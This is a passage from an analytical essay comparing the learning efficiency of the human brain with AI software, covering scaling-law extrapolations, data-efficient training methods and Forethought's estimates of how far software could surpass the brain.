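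Teachers also decide the order in which people learn things. The BabyLM results showed that sorting text from easy to hard does little for language models, perhaps because every token gives a model something to learn from, whatever the order. Order matters more when rewards are rare. Before DreamerV3, agents needed either human data or a curriculum that adapted to them to find a diamond in Minecraft. The levels of ARC-AGI-3 also form a curriculum, since later ones combine the mechanics of earlier ones, as *Schema* explains. But a curriculum helps only if the learner takes the right lesson from each step. Rodionov cites an analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which some agents finished an early level without learning a rule that worked on later ones.

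### The brain's learning rule

The brain might also be better at turning each experience into changes in its connections. Artificial networks do this with backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. For a neuron j inside the network, the basic calculation is

error at j = s_j × Σ_k (w_jk × error at k),

where k runs over the neurons that j sends signals to, w_jk is the strength of each connection, and s_j is how strongly j responds to a small change in its input. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. Each connection then changes in proportion to the signal it carried and the error at the neuron that received it.

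It is hard to see how neurons could do this. Synapses carry signals one way, so the errors would need a return path with connection strengths that matched those of the forward path. The brain would also have to keep forward signals separate from error signals, retain the forward signals while it calculated the errors, and coordinate the changes across many layers.

Researchers have proposed several rules that avoid some of these problems:

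- In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of another. The neurons adjust until the mismatches are small, and each synapse then changes according to the mismatch near it.
- In equilibrium propagation, the network settles into a stable state, then settles again with its output nudged towards the right answer. Each synapse changes according to the difference between the two states.
- In target propagation, a second set of connections learns to run the network in reverse and gives each layer a target to aim for.

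These rules suit neurons, which are noisy and can use only the information that reaches them. A GPU can store every signal exactly and send errors wherever a program needs them, so it gains little from avoiding backpropagation and may lose a lot. Neurons can all settle at the same time, but a GPU has to compute each round of settling. Backpropagation takes about 6N FLOP per token, including the forward pass. A settling network that needed 50 rounds at 2N FLOP each would take 100N, about 17 times as much.

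None of the proposed alternatives to backpropagation has matched it in training large language models, and there is no good evidence that they would save data or computation there. Researchers have also spent more than a decade looking for better ways to use backpropagation's error signals. Adam, a 2014 method that adjusts the size of each parameter's changes, is still widely used, although newer methods such as Muon have brought some real gains. The brain's learning rule is unknown and could still have an advantage that the proposed ones lack. People can learn from one experience after another without losing most of what they knew, whereas a network trained only on new material tends to forget the old. But replay may be part of the reason, in which case the brain's learning rule alone wouldn't explain the difference.

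## Brain size and learning from limited data

People might need little data simply because their brains are so large. A human brain has about 36 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has parameters, and larger networks tend to learn more from each example. A species can evolve a larger brain, though it will need more food, but no animal can get more than a lifetime's experience.

Steven Byrnes thinks this explanation is coherent but wrong, because brains and language models differ in much more than size. For example, people keep learning all their lives, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a Transformer. Attempts to estimate the effect of size mostly rely on a formula for language models.

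### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula, often called the Chinchilla law, to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

A, B and L have different meanings here than in the earlier headroom formulas. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^-2, or about 14%. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since no one can fully predict what a writer will write next. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited training data. The published constants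 are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

For a fixed amount of training compute, a larger network has to make do with fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when 1% more parameters would help exactly as much as 1% more data, which happens when

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

In practice, this gives the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind tested the idea by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

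*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-token rule only minimizes loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who want small models that are cheap to run often use far more text than it recommends. The brain gets far less data than the rule would suggest. At one data point a second, it would need 63 million years to get 20 per synapse.

### How undertrained the brain would be

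With Forethought's one parameter per synapse and one data point a second, N = 10^14 and D = 10^9. The published constants then give

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(10^14)^0.34 + 410.7/(10^9)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.007 + 1.240 = 2.937.

Almost all the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of data. To find the model that reaches the same loss with the least compute, we need values of N and D whose two terms also add up to 1.247 but are in the best balance. That makes the size term 0.563 and the data term 0.684, so

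N = (406.4/0.563)^(1/0.34) ≈ 2.5 × 10^8

D = (410.7/0.684)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.4 × 10^9.

By the 6ND rule, training this model takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. Training the brain-sized network takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 47,000 times as much (4.7 OOMs).

The exact constants make little difference to the saving. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The unrounded constants give a saving of 4.5 OOMs, the same figure Besiroglu calculated for Forethought, and the refitted constants give 4.7. Forethought calls the calculation a "naive extrapolation" and uses a range of 1 to 5 OOMs for it in its estimate of total headroom.

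### Why the law can't describe a brain literally

A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s could train the smaller model in about three and a half hours. The resulting language model would have 250 million parameters and could not do what an adult can.

The calculation goes wrong in the other direction too. By the 6ND rule, DeepMind used 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train Chinchilla, almost exactly the figure for the brain. If the scaling law applied to brains, Chinchilla would show what the brain's compute can achieve when divided well between size and data. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, a whole point lower than the brain's, so it should have been far more capable than a person. Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions on MMLU correctly, a record at the time, but it could not have done a researcher's job.

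Part of the problem is that the loss measures only how well a model predicts text. By 2022, language models were better than people at predicting the next token, so a fairly small model may really match a person at that task. The law doesn't cover the other things people need to be good at.

The calculation also applies the law far outside the range where anyone has tested it. A network of 10^14 parameters is about 6,000 times as large as the largest network in the original experiments, and a dataset of 10^9 points is a fifth the size of the smallest dataset in them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law poorly predicts the loss of larger training runs from smaller ones, and that its errors grow with the difference in compute.

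Networks with very little data for their size are a particular problem. Besiroglu and colleagues left five training runs out of their main fit because the losses were unexpectedly high, up to 70% above those of models with similar compute. These runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, less than 0.4. On Forethought's assumptions, the brain's ratio is at least 10,000 times lower than that.

Finally, the constants describe Transformers trained on text. If a brain learned as much from each second as a Transformer learns from two million tokens, it would already have the equivalent of 20 tokens per parameter and wouldn't be undertrained. Few people would guess a number that high, but even a smaller advantage in learning per second would reduce the saving.

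### Counting data points and parameters

The choice of one data point per second has some basis in the brain's compute. At six FLOP per synapse per data point, a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s could process 1.7 data points per second. But this assumes that every synapse is active for every data point, whereas Carlsmith's firing rates imply that at most about a tenth of them are active in any tenth of a second. In that respect the brain is more like a mixture of experts, in which N counts only the active parameters. The same compute could then process more data points, using fewer parameters for each.

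The table keeps the brain's compute at 6 × 10^23 FLOP and divides it in different ways, using the published constants.

| Active parameters | Data points per second | Compute saved by the best division (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 10^13 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 10^12 | 100 | 1.3 |
| 10^11 | 1,000 | 0.2 |

These figures are only illustrative, because the law leaves out inactive experts, which also improve a model. The saving ranges from enormous to almost nothing across the rows, and nobody knows which row is closest to the brain.

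The data shortage disappears if we count the brain's raw input. The retina transmits 10 million bits a second, so at 4 bits per token, vision alone supplies the equivalent of 2.5 million tokens a second. Over thirty years, that comes to 25 tokens per synapse, slightly more than the rule recommends. But the brain can't process all this input the way a Transformer processes text, because by the 6ND rule, that would take 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP.

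The number of parameters matters just as much. With 10^9 data points, a network of 10^14 parameters has almost the same loss as one of 10^13, because data limits both, but it uses ten times as much compute. The apparent saving is therefore 3.7 OOMs if ten synapses are worth one parameter, 4.7 if each synapse is worth one, and 5.7 if each is worth ten.

There are reasons to adjust the exchange rate between synapses and parameters in both directions. If dendrites do a lot of computation, a simple count of synapses understates the size of the brain's network. But an artificial network for images can use one set of parameters to detect edges everywhere in a picture, while the visual cortex needs separate synapses for each location. Thousands of synapses may then be equivalent to one parameter.

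### How much data a larger network saves

Even taken at face value, the law implies that size saves only a modest amount of data. The brain-sized network in the calculation has 400,000 times as many parameters as the small model that matches it, but it still needs about an eighth as much data. This is close to the limit under the law, because a network of any size needs at least an eighth or a ninth of the data that a well-balanced model needs for the same loss.

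Greater size can save more data when the comparison model is small relative to its training data. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 per active parameter. A network with 10^14 parameters could reach the same loss with 1.7 trillion tokens by the published constants, or 0.5 trillion by the refitted ones. This is roughly 20 to 65 times less data, or 1.3 to 1.8 OOMs. V4-Pro's training text is 4.6 OOMs larger than the number of words a person hears and reads by age 30, so size would account for about a third of the difference. It would account for less if V4-Pro's inactive experts count towards its size.

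### Training with little text and plenty of compute

Researchers have begun to study directly how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text when compute is not a constraint, because pretraining compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) reports that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold.

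Kim and colleagues limited their models to 200 million tokens of training text. Repeating the text helped at first, but after too many passes the models overfitted, learning quirks of the training text that don't apply to other text. Larger models also overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The Chinchilla law can't represent this, because in its formula more parameters always lower the loss.

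The researchers fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so that the model keeps only patterns that recur in the data. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models again did better than smaller ones, and the researchers could estimate the loss of an infinitely large model.

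They also tried ensembles, training several models on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averaging their predictions. This may help because each model picks up different useful features of the text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Data saved |
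|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.3-fold |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 3.17 | 5.2-fold |

The last two rows are extrapolations, but the measured savings were not much smaller. The best single model, with 1.4 billion parameters, performed as well as a standard model trained on 2.1 times as much text, and an ensemble of five such models performed as well as a standard model trained on 3.75 times as much. The savings were similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens of training text.

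These savings took a great deal of compute. The single model made eight passes over the text, which comes to 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP by the 6ND rule. By the 20-token rule, so little text calls for a model with only 10 million parameters, and training that model for one pass would take about a thousandth as much compute. The ensemble used roughly ten times as much compute as the single model to reduce the text needed by a further factor of only 1.8. It used more because it had five members and each made about twice as many passes.

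This is more direct evidence about size than the Chinchilla law provides, and it supports the same conclusion, that making a Transformer larger helps it learn from scarce text but with diminishing returns. However, the largest model had 7 parameters per token, which is still far from the brain's 100,000 synapses for each of Forethought's data points.

The final model doesn't have to be large. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single model with an eighth as many parameters on a mixture of that text and the original. This smaller model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Surprisingly, a model could also outperform another of the same size after learning from text the other had generated.

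Kim and colleagues achieved a larger reduction in data when they gave an existing model extra training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings. They count this as a 17.5-fold reduction. Some of the reduction reflects weak settings in the original method, since smaller batches of examples alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The starting model had also already learned from a very large body of text.

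### Text that a model writes for itself

Ordinary training teaches a language model how the words within a document relate to one another, but not how one document relates to another. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to capture this missing information. They found pairs of similar documents in the training text and taught a model to write the second when given the first. They then used the model to write new documents based on the whole collection. For example, from a post about coffee houses in San Diego, it produced an essay on espresso machines.

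In one experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens but had only 10 billion tokens of real text. Repeating the real text 20 times gave an average score of 47.7% on six question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised this to 50.0%, and using 200 billion tokens of unrepeated real text raised it to 53.2%. The synthetic text provided 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of data, as they often do, adding the synthetic text was equivalent to having about 3.5 times as much real text (20^0.42). In a run five times as long, the synthetic text provided 48% of the benefit.

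The two methods each used about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP in the final training run, but this excludes the compute used to make the synthetic text. The model that wrote the text had also been pretrained, and if that run was as long as the final one, the synthetic-text method used more than twice as much compute in total as simple repetition. About 15% of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 2% of the real ones, although the rate fell to 9% in the longer run.

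### Contests and companies

The NanoGPT Slowrun is an open contest to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. The text is about 75 million words, fewer than a 13-year-old has heard. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that within a few weeks an ensemble of ten models, each with 1.8 billion parameters, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data. One pass through the text by all ten models takes as much compute as training one of them on a billion new tokens, and any further passes take additional compute.

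A later method raised the data saving to about 12.9-fold. It also needed only about 56 passes to match a strong ensemble that had used 256, so better algorithms can reduce the compute needed to learn from less data. But for a model of the same size, 56 passes over 100 million tokens still take more than five times as much compute as one pass over a billion.

Some investors are betting on much larger gains. In January 2026 they put $180 million into Flapping Airplanes, a research company founded in late 2025 that wants to build AI that learns from far less data. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports the company's estimate that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. Comparing word counts alone gives about the same 5 to 6 OOMs, but ignores other sensory input and what evolution supplied. The company is considering new training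 objectives and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used to train nearly all neural networks.

In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Cahn explains why the investment firm Sequoia backed the company, arguing that developers have run out of internet text, so data now limits AI more than compute does. Cahn adds that research of this kind may take five to ten years to pay off. By October, Flapping Airplanes had raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its January value (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). The funding shows that investors take the possibility seriously, but it is not evidence that such a method exists.

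Flapping Airplanes aims to reduce both data and compute. This is harder than reducing data alone, because ensembles, repeated passes and synthetic text all save data by using more compute.

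## Why software could become more efficient than the brain

If AI software became as efficient as the brain, its further progress would depend on K, the efficiency gap between the brain and the best possible software. Forethought lists seven ways to improve on a human learner and multiplies the gains together.

| Source of gain | Multiplier | OOMs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training data | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 | Chinchilla law |
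| More relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Hours of focused study |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Guess |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 | Guess |
| The best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Differences between people |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Guess |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Guess |
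| All seven | 7,300 to 9 × 10^13 | 4 to 14 | |

Forethought considers 14 OOMs extremely high and suspects that some of the gains overlap, so it lowers the top of the range to 10 and estimates K at 4 to 10 OOMs. For the entries marked as guesses, it asked people with relevant expertise how large each gain might be and had others review the answers.

### More, more relevant and better data

The entry for more data has the widest range and is the only one based on a formal calculation, which extrapolates the Chinchilla law to a brain-sized network. That calculation could be off by several OOMs, depending on how one counts the brain's parameters and data. If the brain already gets about the right amount of data for its size, this entry adds nothing and the total falls to between 3 and 9 OOMs.

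AI developers already have this advantage, because they train their models on at least as many tokens per parameter as the law recommends. If the advantage is worth 3 OOMs and an AI system still needs 4 OOMs more compute than a brain, the system's learning must be 7 OOMs less efficient than the brain's in other respects. The total headroom is the same, but researchers have more left to discover than the 4-OOM gap suggests.

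Software could be trained on more relevant data than a human expert gets. Forethought estimates that a machine learning expert averages at most eight hours of focused, relevant learning a day, and plausibly much less, given the time spent on subjects like poetry and history. Eight hours out of 24 gives the factor of 3. Counting only the hours spent studying machine learning gives a factor of more than 10. Someone who starts at 20 and studies it for 40 hours a week, 48 weeks a year, has studied for 19,200 hours by the age of 30. Thirty years contain about 263,000 hours, nearly 14 times as many.

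But some of the other hours are useful too, because an AI researcher also needs to read, do arithmetic and understand what colleagues want, and learned most of that before age 20. Forecasters could also count part of this gain twice if they leave sleep out of the brain's lifetime compute, since that already removes some of the hours that this entry treats as waste.

Software could learn more efficiently from better data, just as people learn much more when an outstanding communicator has prepared the material. Forethought thinks the improvement could be anywhere from 3-fold to 300-fold. Some evidence from language models supports the lower part of that range. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of training datasets by Li, Fang and colleagues, who report a tenfold gain in efficiency from their own carefully filtered dataset.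 Most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency.

Those gains came from choosing among existing web pages. There is some theoretical reason to think that material written for a particular learner might do far better. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2022 finding by Sorscher and colleagues that error can fall exponentially as data grows if the examples are selected well enough. Under the Chinchilla law, halving the loss due to limited data takes about 12 times as much data. Under an exponential law, each halving would take only a fixed amount of extra data.

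Some of these gains may be available only once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is true of filtering pretraining text, but that developers may be able to keep producing more data for the later stages of training, perhaps with AI designing the exercises. Producing that data takes computation, which the multiplier leaves out.

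Relevance and quality are hard to separate. A perfect course for an AI researcher would leave out whatever they didn't need, so its relevance is part of its quality. Multiplying 10 by 300 assumes that the 300-fold gain comes entirely from explaining the same material better.

### A better learning algorithm

A synapse can change only in response to signals that reach it, and the brain can't copy a learned change from one synapse to another. An artificial network that uses the same weights to detect edges at 1,000 positions in a picture can learn from all 1,000 at once, while each of the visual cortex's separate detectors learns from only one position. Forethought estimates that escaping such constraints could improve efficiency by between 3-fold and 100-fold.

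Chips don't have these constraints, which makes this one of the more convincing entries. But developers have used shared weights and backpropagation for decades, and their systems still seem to need far more compute than a brain to become expert. To get this gain on top of the brain's efficiency, developers would have to combine these methods with whatever the brain does better, and the two may not combine well. A learning method that evolved to work with local signals might gain a lot from more information, or not benefit at all.

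Human variation is useful evidence because it comes from real learners. Some people learn much faster than others, though their brains are about the same size and use about as much energy. A person who masters a subject in a third of the usual time has used about a third of the compute. The typical human brain therefore learns less than is possible with 10^24 FLOP.

How much this adds depends on who is used as the baseline. The 10^24 FLOP in the brain anchor is meant to produce an expert, and experts in AI research are already unusually good at learning that kind of material, so they are closer to the best learner than an average person is. People also differ in how well they were taught and how much time they spent on the subject, but the data entries already count those differences. The remaining differences are in how well their brains learn, which the next entry also covers.

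That entry, for better learning algorithms, is meant to cover any fundamental improvements not listed elsewhere. The argument for it is that evolution is a blind search, so it is unlikely to have found the best algorithm. This is reasonable, but it provides no estimate of how much better an algorithm could be. Changes to AI software can improve efficiency more than 30-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing the older LSTM design with early Transformers improved it 352-fold at the scale of 2023's models, though they extrapolated a long way from small experiments. But the LSTM may have been a much worse starting point than the brain, and so easier to improve.

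### Communication between copies

People pass on what they know by talking and writing, which are slow. Copies of an AI system could exchange parameters or internal states directly, and Forethought estimates the gain from this at 3- to 10-fold.

Copying probably doesn't belong in an estimate of learning efficiency. K compares the compute that a brain and the best possible software need to produce one expert, and copying the expert doesn't change that. Suppose a company trains a system with 10^24 FLOP and runs a million copies. If we divide the training compute among the copies, each took 10^18 FLOP, 6 OOMs less than a person. If we don't divide it, copying saves no training compute, so neither way of counting gives 3 to 10.

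Copies of a model can also pool what they learn during training, and large training runs already do this. Many copies process different pieces of text at the same time, and the system combines their changes after each step. This shortens training but takes about the same total computation.

Better communication would mainly help after training. AI researchers who could share everything they understood would duplicate less work and have fewer misunderstandings. Forethought's broad measure of software progress includes such gains. But at its conversion rate between copies and training efficiency, making a team as productive as one ten times its size would count as only half an OOM of training efficiency. Leaving out the entry for communication changes the total only slightly, to between 3.4 and 13 OOMs.

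### Whether the gains multiply

Multiplying the seven numbers assumes that each improvement helps as much alongside the others as it would alone. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption on a set of improvements to small language models. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM they started from. In OOMs, the combined gain was two-thirds of the sum of the separate ones.

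If the gains beyond the brain shrank in the same proportion, the range of 4 to 14 OOMs would become 2.6 to 9.4. The experiment involved quite different improvements, so the closeness of the top to Forethought's 10 is partly luck. The change to the bottom matters more, because Forethought lowered only the top of its range to allow for overlap. Six of the seven entries contribute a factor of 3 to the bottom, and those factors can overlap just as easily.

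Gains also fail to multiply when they apply to different parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the case of two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂,

where A is the overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose that half of a person's learning goes into general abilities, such as seeing and speaking, and half into a profession. Textbooks that made the professional half 300 times as efficient would reduce the total by slightly less than half. To get the full 300-fold gain, the general half would have to improve as much.

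Some components can't improve much. Cunningham and colleagues mention kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a network's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% efficiency, research can at most double its efficiency.

There is also a statistical reason to expect a narrower range than 4 to 14 OOMs. The total is 4 only if every multiplier is at its minimum, and 14 only if every multiplier is at its maximum. If the multipliers were independent, and each was equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, there would be a 90% chance that the total is between about 6.5 and 11 OOMs. But the errors are probably not independent, because someone who is too optimistic about better data may well be too optimistic about better algorithms.

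### Upward and downward gains

Forethought claims these gains only as more ability for the same compute, not as the same ability for less compute. The two kinds of gain are the same size if new software has the same advantage at every scale, but some innovations, such as the Transformer, help more at larger scales.

Suppose a new network design has these advantages over an old one:

| Compute used by the new design | Compute the old design needs to match it | Advantage |
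|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | 10-fold |
| 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 100-fold |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 1,000-fold |

Suppose a company has been training an old model design with 10^24 FLOP and switches to a more efficient one. If it trains the new design with the same compute, it gets a model that would have taken 10^27 FLOP with the old design, an upward gain of 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). If it only wants to match its old model, it needs 10^22 FLOP, a downward gain of 2 OOMs.

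Large downward gains from the brain's level are hard to believe. Taking 4 OOMs off 10^24 FLOP leaves 10^20, which a chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in about a day. Taking off 10 OOMs leaves 10^14, which would take the same chip a tenth of a second. By the 6ND rule, 10^14 FLOP is enough to train a network with a billion parameters on about 17,000 tokens, perhaps two chapters of a textbook. No algorithm could produce an expert from so little text. An upward gain of 10 OOMs faces no such obvious barrier, because the learner still has the full 10^24 FLOP.

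Upward gains are almost impossible to check. A gain of 10 OOMs over the brain means doing with 10^24 FLOP what a human-like learner would do with 10^34 FLOP, which is equivalent to ten billion lifetimes of learning in a single mind. Nobody knows what such a learner could do, so it is unclear what the software would have to match.

The largest entry on the list also began as a downward gain. The Chinchilla calculation finds the network that needs the least compute to predict as well as the brain-sized one, and Forethought treats the reduction in compute as an upward gain. The same law can also be used to calculate the upward gain directly. Dividing the brain's compute optimally between parameters and data lowers the loss from 2.94 to 1.93. The upward gain is the extra compute a brain-sized network would need to reach that loss, which depends on how the network is scaled up. If it kept its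 10^14 parameters, it would need 400 times as much data, or 12,000 years of experience. That would take 400 times as much compute, so the gain is 2.6 OOMs. If the network grew in proportion to its data, the gain would be 5.1 OOMs.

Adding K to G raises a similar problem, because G is a downward distance and Forethought's K is an upward one. The sum is exact only if the advantage of better software doesn't depend on scale. Forecasters often mix the two kinds of distance. For example, Genewein and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, then treat improvements in it as equivalent to having more chips.

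Upward gains can run out too if compute stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is now the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T is 1,000, raising A from 10 to 1,000 makes the system 100 times as capable. Raising A further does nothing until T grows as well, because the better algorithms need more compute than the company has. Nobody knows how close AI is to this extreme. If it is at all close, the upward gains available on fixed hardware could be much smaller than 10 OOMs, even if much better algorithms exist.

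### Whether the ranges are wide enough

Most of the multipliers stop at 10, 30, 100 or 300, and physics doesn't explain why. When the report appeared on LessWrong, one reader asked why better learning algorithms should give at most a 30-fold gain rather than 300-fold or 3 million-fold, and why better data should give at most 300-fold. The reader saw little in known physical limits, such as Landauer's principle, to rule out larger numbers, and worried that the amount of modelling built on these guesses would make them look better supported than they were.

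Tom Davidson, one of the report's two authors, agreed that the entry for better algorithms was especially weak. He had added it after a reviewer pointed out that there could be further fundamental improvements, because leaving them out would have made the estimate too low. He also accepted that the uncertainty was much greater than the model's range implied and that a reader could reasonably use a wider range. Forethought's report acknowledges that escaping physical constraints and fundamental improvements could each plausibly be worth more than its upper estimate.

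But Davidson thought the list was some evidence, because the interviews might have turned up no important way to improve on the brain, and they turned up several. This seems to support the claim that K is greater than zero, since brains have handicaps that chips don't share and some people learn faster than others. It is much weaker evidence about whether K is nearer 4 or 14, because the sizes of the improvements are mostly guesses that nobody has tested.

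Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, found an error in the sum. In February 2025, Davidson and colleagues had put the gains beyond the brain at 4 to 12 OOMs. The August report first gave the same range, then lowered the top to 10. Finnveden added up the upper ends and got 14 rather than 12. Davidson corrected the total but left the final figure at 10, which doubled the allowance for overlap from 2 OOMs to 4 without any new argument about the size of the overlap.

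Finnveden also doubted that the high end was so extreme, since the question was what arbitrarily advanced technology could achieve. Finnveden gave the example of transistor costs, which fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, but admitted that it was somewhat cherry-picked. Davidson replied that transistors had started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas these software gains would have to start from the brain's level. Energy use is a closer comparison, and the brain's energy efficiency is about 6 OOMs below Landauer's limit. Davidson thought 16 OOMs was a reasonable upper bound for someone else to use, but personally found it too high.

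Past progress in AI is the main reason for caution, since Epoch AI had found no gain much larger than the 100-fold (2-OOM) fall over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues now estimate that this compute fell 700-fold (2.8 OOMs) between 2019 and 2026. If both figures are right, the other four years brought only a further sevenfold gain. Savings at GPT-2's level may be running out, though the two estimates could also differ because of their methods.

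Finnveden noticed that these are downward gains, which everyone expects to be smaller. Davidson had not considered this, and agreed that it weakened the historical argument against a high upper bound. To measure the upward gain, researchers would have to train the best model they could today with GPT-2's compute, then work out how much compute 2019 methods would have needed to match it. Davidson knew of no such data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) raises the possibility that the gain in ability at fixed compute grows substantially with the compute budget, but leaves the measurement to future work.

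Gundlach and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the advantage grows with scale. At the level of ability a Transformer reaches with 10^15 FLOP, they can account for a gain of less than 100-fold from improvements made between 2012 and 2023. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimate a gain of 3,360-fold, or 3.5 OOMs. This supports Finnveden's point, since an advantage that grows with scale makes upward gains larger than downward ones. But the whole field took eleven years to make those gains, and even the larger estimate, most of which is extrapolated, is below the bottom of Forethought's range for K.

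## Why AI software might not reach the brain's efficiency

The gains on Forethought's list are all improvements on software that already learns as efficiently as a brain. The brain shows that a physical system can become an expert with 20 watts of power and thirty years of experience, but this doesn't establish that a program running on today's chips can do the same.

If 10^24 FLOP is enough to imitate a brain as it learns, software can in principle be that efficient. But Carlsmith's estimate assumes adequate memory and data transfer, the areas where chips compare worst with brains.

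### Memory, sparse activity and wiring

The brain's learning algorithm suits the hardware it evolved with. A synapse stores the strength of a connection and applies it in the same place, so the brain doesn't have to fetch it from elsewhere. Most synapses are silent at any moment and need little energy until a spike arrives. Neurons are slow, but billions of them work at once, joined by perhaps 850,000 kilometres of fibre.

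A GPU stores most of its numbers away from where it does arithmetic. It is therefore efficient when it can fetch a parameter once and apply it to thousands of tokens, as in language model training, but inefficient when every operation needs a different number. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, estimates that a high-end GPU can do about 10^15 FLOP/s but only about 10^12 memory operations per second, so it has to do about 1,000 FLOP for each number it fetches to use its full arithmetic capacity. Simulating a spike at a synapse requires only a multiplication and an addition, and the GPU may then have to write the synapse's new strength back to memory.

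This could remove a large part of G. Cannell estimates about 10^14 spikes per second at the brain's synapses, or 10^23 in a lifetime. If each spike took one memory operation, a GPU would need 10^11 seconds to process them all, enough time for 10^26 FLOP of ordinary training. Measured in GPU time, ASARA at 10^28 FLOP would then be 2 OOMs behind the brain instead of 4. Cannell estimates that training the equivalent of a brain on GPUs would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The range is that wide mainly because nobody knows how much memory speed will matter.

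Programmers could avoid the worst of this, for example by having many copies of a network learn from different experiences at once, so that each fetched parameter serves all of them. But copies that learn side by side can't build on earlier lessons the way a person's tenth year of school builds on the ninth. Sparse activity also makes sharing harder, since each copy would use different synapses at any moment.

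Communication between chips may be a smaller problem. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes imagines 400 chips that each simulate a cube of brain 13.5 millimetres across. Most fibres are short enough to stay inside one cube, so the chips would exchange roughly a thousandth as many signals as the brain's synapses receive. This estimate is loose, because a second way of counting the fibres that cross a boundary gives a number 17 times as high.

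Chips also have strengths that the brain's algorithm could never use. They perform sequential steps about ten million times faster than neurons. According to neuroscientists' "100-step rule", anything people do at the speed of perception can involve at most about 100 sequential steps. Some of the brain's machinery may exist only to cope with neurons' slowness. Byrnes thinks this is true of the whole cerebellum, which contains at least half of the brain's neurons. A program on a chip could leave such machinery out.

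Cannell compares AI software with video games. Each new generation of consoles made new kinds of game possible, and within a few years programmers were getting nearly everything they could out of the hardware. No programmer, however clever, could run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari. On this view, each kind of hardware has its own software limit, and researchers reach it fairly soon. Hardware does seem to limit what software can do, but it is doubtful that AI researchers will reach the limit so quickly, because they don't know how the brain learns, whereas game programmers knew what they wanted the machine to compute.

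### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

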